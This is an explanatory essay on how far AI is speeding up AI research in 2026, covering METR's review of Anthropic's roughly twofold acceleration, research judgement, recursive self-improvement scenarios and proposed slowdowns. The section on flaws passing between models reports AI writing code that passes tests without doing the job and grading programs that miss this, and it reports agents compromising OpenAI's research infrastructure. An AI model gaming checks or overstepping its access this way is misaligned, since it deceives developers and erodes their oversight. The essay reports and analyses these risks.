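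The evaluators saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help with research for months before the public sees it, or without ever being released. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

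Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

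The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. This assumption affects how many points separate two strong models, and therefore how fast recent progress looks. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

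METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. It offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case combining models from different developers could distort the comparison.

Epoch's public index gives a rough check for the industry as a whole. The best score rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. Epoch had estimated 14 points a year for the two years to September 2026. The ratio of the two rates is also about 1.4, though the periods overlap and two models are very few to base a trend on.

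The measured acceleration also depends on timing, because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later progress look like a larger acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models make that harder to believe because they continue the faster trend. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's model reports, to 1.9.

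I take the evidence for some acceleration as fairly good, but a precise doubling depends on how one measures it.

### Why METR ruled out training compute

A company could speed up its models' progress by increasing its training compute faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, including separate data for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

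Anthropic's public statements are consistent with that, since most of its 2026 models, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strongest models may be exceptions.

If training compute grew no faster than before, better methods and data must explain the extra progress. People could have developed these without AI, for example because Anthropic hired more researchers or because reinforcement learning opened up new easy improvements. METR therefore had to judge separately how much AI contributed.

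### Where the 80% comes from

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI was responsible for most of the difference, perhaps about 80%. METR describes this as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so readers cannot retrace the estimate.

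In published interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup in AI progress. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace. AI then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2), which is the figure the AI Futures Project used in its forecasts.

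Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping researchers for METR's estimate to be right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Part of overall progress comes from training compute, so doubling the total would take perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as much progress in software. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas are harder to find after several months at the faster pace, so she puts the increase needed today at about tenfold.

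Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large groups coordinate badly and duplicate one another's work. Her result is close to the twelvefold gain reported in the Slack polls, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people had a better record of estimating their own speedup.

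METR also reports that AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". A tenfold increase in labour would therefore have to come mainly from AI helping people work much faster.

### The case for crediting chips

Tadepalli gives a different explanation for part of the increase. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR's finding about training compute is consistent with this explanation, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs larger.

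Under the formula above, if AI raises labour and Anthropic raises research compute by the same factor, software progress speeds up by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives about 44% for AI.

The amount of AI help needed to double overall progress also depends on research compute. If compute stays on its old path, labour must increase sixfold. If labour and compute grow together, an increase of about 2.7-fold in each is enough. The 2.7-fold figure is below the median in Anthropic's staff poll and far below the twelvefold figure from October.

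Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. The growth would be smaller if extra chips were scarce or the company could not move them quickly from other uses. By this argument, the company gave researchers more chips because AI had produced more to test, so AI could arguably be credited with the progress that came from those chips. But the distinction between gains from AI itself and gains from extra chips matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which progress has to keep accelerating with no additional hardware.

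### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the missing material consists of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material would help most in deciding between METR's explanation and Tadepalli's. Estimates of algorithmic progress would show directly whether methods had improved faster, without relying on benchmarks that Anthropic's best models have nearly solved.

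*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers also have to take this finding largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The unredacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

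Anthropic also disclosed less about its own estimates in public than in private. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

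METR disclosed possible influences on its work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

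### A comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI has its own version of the Epoch index, the OpenAI ECI. In its November post on research acceleration, the company presents this index as an output of research, alongside code changes and experiments. Such an index is a better counterpart to METR's main measure than OpenAI's figures on agent use, because it tracks how good the models are.

The LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's November data casts doubt on METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so similar AI assistance should have produced a similar speedup. Researchers' use of agents had risen by about 900% since July, and the code figures, read naively, implied an eightfold productivity gain. But the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

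This fits the idea that much of the extra output never becomes extra research. It is weaker evidence that progress has not sped up, because researchers with better tools might run larger or more informative experiments rather than more experiments. OpenAI's public models have also stayed close to Anthropic's. If AI had doubled the pace at one company and done little at the other, a gap between their models should have begun to appear, unless the slower company found improvements elsewhere. In September, OpenAI said its agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but it expected overall progress to increase less than its counts of code and experiments.

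### Does this make an intelligence explosion more likely?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's assessment led him to think it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, since AI is already better at this work, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks a software intelligence explosion is only moderately more likely than he did before, since full automation need not lead to one.

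Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large increase in labour.

His view of how labour affects total effort changed less. In his reading, progress roughly doubled because labour grew faster while compute did not, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would make extra researchers useless. Chips could still become a bottleneck later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. But if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its research compute, the speedup is weaker evidence of what labour can do without more chips.

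Davidson became slightly more confident that additional effort leads to better models, because reinforcement learning made progress easier than researchers had expected. If progress accelerated without AI's help or much more human labour, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which also strengthens the feedback loop. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by disputing that progress accelerated, as METR's lower estimates allow, or by attributing the acceleration to extra chips.

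He thinks AI progress may or may not explode after full automation, and he is less confident that it will than the AI Futures Project is. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks society could not handle.

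## What is missing before a model could build its successor, and what precautions exist?

Models mostly lack research judgement. People at the leading companies still choose which problems to work on, decide which results to believe, and commit the chips for large training runs. After testing an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. The precautions so far are company thresholds, outside reviews on terms the companies help set, and short voluntary delays.

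### The decisions people still make

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an engineer's career. New engineers get fully specified tasks, such as repairing an export button. More experienced engineers get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now often find the method for a goal someone else has set, but it is still much worse than people at choosing the goal.

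Feedback on such choices is slow. A program can time a piece of code in seconds, but a new research direction may take months to produce results. If it fails, the team may not know whether the idea was bad or they carried it out badly.

Interpreting results also takes judgement, because a high score in a small experiment doesn't guarantee that a method will work in a large model. For example, the Claude agents' method for supervising a stronger model scored well but did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

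A large training run combines these difficulties. It takes months, may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and gives the developer one result to learn from. Experienced people also get these decisions wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. As of September 2026, people at OpenAI still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### Tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that no program can mark. In one, models designed new evaluations, meaning tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's bar must therefore be lower than being useful to its own staff.

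In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, probably the same task or a similar one.

Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, showed a similar weakness in more practical work. In June, METR (2026) gave it METR's 38 hardest software tasks, and it solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge projects lasting several weeks.

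Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step in an investigation. It used 129 real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and took a step that sent the work off course. Anthropic showed various models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

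The sample favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative would look good. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the first kind of decision and 20% of the second would beat researchers overall only if more than about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor.

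The test is better evidence of improvement, since every model faced the same 129 moments. With a sample of that size, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge's ratings might also be biased toward suggestions written by a model like itself, although the 20% result shows that it does not automatically favour Claude. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

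### Will training supply judgement?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more skill that models lack at first and later acquire. People once doubted that a language model could explain a joke or work out what someone else believes, and models learned to do both. The 129-session test and METR's ratings of evaluation designs both show improvement within a year, though from a low level.

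Anthropic also argues that AI progress needs less inspiration than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, developers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude does well. Research could therefore speed up greatly even if Claude never acquires good research taste. Anthropic estimates that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, so with Claude doing the rest, each researcher could direct far more research than before.

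The opposing view is that current methods cannot teach this skill well. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, and success in choosing a research direction is both. A company makes only a few such choices a year and never learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Anthropic accepts that it is unclear whether today's training methods and network designs can produce this kind of judgement.

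Records of past research could provide some of the missing feedback. In Anthropic's test, a model sees a session with the end hidden and proposes the next step, and its answer is graded against what happened. A developer could train models the same way. This should work best for decisions whose consequences appear within hours or days. It would help less with directions nobody has tried, because the records contain no outcome to grade against. If this is right, models' judgement about individual experiments should improve well before their judgement about whole research programmes.

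Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Three scenarios and a target date

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures.

1. Progress stalls. Judgement might turn out not to come from more compute and data, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving. But judgement is the hardest capability to measure, so this is weaker reassurance than it sounds.
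2. AI does most of the work of building AI while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks this is where things are probably heading. It expects the slowest remaining human step, such as code review, to limit the pace. Its staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.
3. AI systems design and build their own successors. The availability of computing power, and the discovery of ways to use it more efficiently, would then set the pace, and people would mostly check the work.

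OpenAI has set a date for something close to the third. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) explains this as an AI that can handle entire research projects on its own. OpenAI now gives the date as March 2028. Models are currently worst at setting research questions. According to Fortune (2026), this system would be able to set its own, although OpenAI intends it to work under human supervision.

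OpenAI believes it met its previous goal, an automated research intern, on time. That is limited evidence about the next goal, since an intern carries out tasks that someone else has defined. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher even earlier, in 2027, unless companies or governments slow down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's measurements, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may approach full automation by the end of that year. This kind of extrapolation assumes that the last part of the work will be as easy to hand over as the first, but companies have handed over the easiest parts first.

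### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment matters more when the model helps build other models, because it may write their training problems, the programs that grade their answers and the tests they must pass before release. Suppose a model sometimes writes code that passes its tests without doing the job. If it also writes grading programs that fail to detect this trick, training will reward the trick in the next model. That model may then cheat more often and write even weaker grading programs.

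Anthropic worries that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood with each generation of models, until people lose control of them. Developers might also lack the tools to tell whether this was happening. Anthropic thinks it equally possible that well-aligned models would find better safety methods than people have, or would stop if they could not.

The usual protection is for people to check the work, but the amount of work to check keeps growing. At October's level of agent use, an OpenAI researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. People don't need to read everything. Programmers have long used automatic tools to translate their code into machine instructions they never look at, but those tools follow fixed rules, while an agent makes choices. One Anthropic employee described days when everything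 breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models trained. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release while it tightened security and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

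### Anthropic's threshold and METR's reviews

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

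In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report whose section on automated research judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, apparently the one for doubled progress. By early November, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself and not METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

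The rule is hard to apply because nobody can measure the pace precisely, and METR's estimate has a wide range. METR also compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within or before that period, the ratio under the policy would be lower. Estimates have changed quickly too. Mowshowitz notes that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. A company could easily pass such a threshold months before it was sure it had.

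A low risk rating may also depend on what models cannot yet do. A separate METR review of the same risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and only secondarily because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it removed nothing.

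### Calls for a slowdown

Senior figures at both companies argued for caution in September. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published "An Alien Mind", which Willison (2026) describes as an essay about recursive self-improvement. Fortune covered his warning about the dangers and the question of a slowdown and safety rules. About a week later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing the race towards self-improving AI.

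Amodei followed this on 30 November with five principles that he wants governments to write into law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new leading model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting period applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety research immediately.

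The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the first essay to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. If six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposed law. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Two weeks is also about as long as METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5, so it leaves little time to fix anything an outside evaluator finds.

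Anthropic has made the main case against slowing down alone. It thinks more time would probably be good for the world, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. If only careful developers slowed down, the least careful could catch up, and everyone might be less safe. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June the company therefore asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

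It would be difficult to check that developers were keeping to an agreement to pause. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose chips, and a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built systems for checking arms treaties, but they took decades to develop the technology and trust these required.

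OpenAI adds that a slowdown has a downside, since an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. It supports legally requiring companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks self-improvement on the current schedule would probably go very badly and might kill everyone. He points out that the companies could choose to stop, or others could stop them.

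OpenAI's experience in August shows that limits on one model may not reduce research much. After finding early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted it to more secure environments. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59% the following week. Researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A law that restricted only the newest models could also do little to reduce research, unless it limited how developers used the freed chips.
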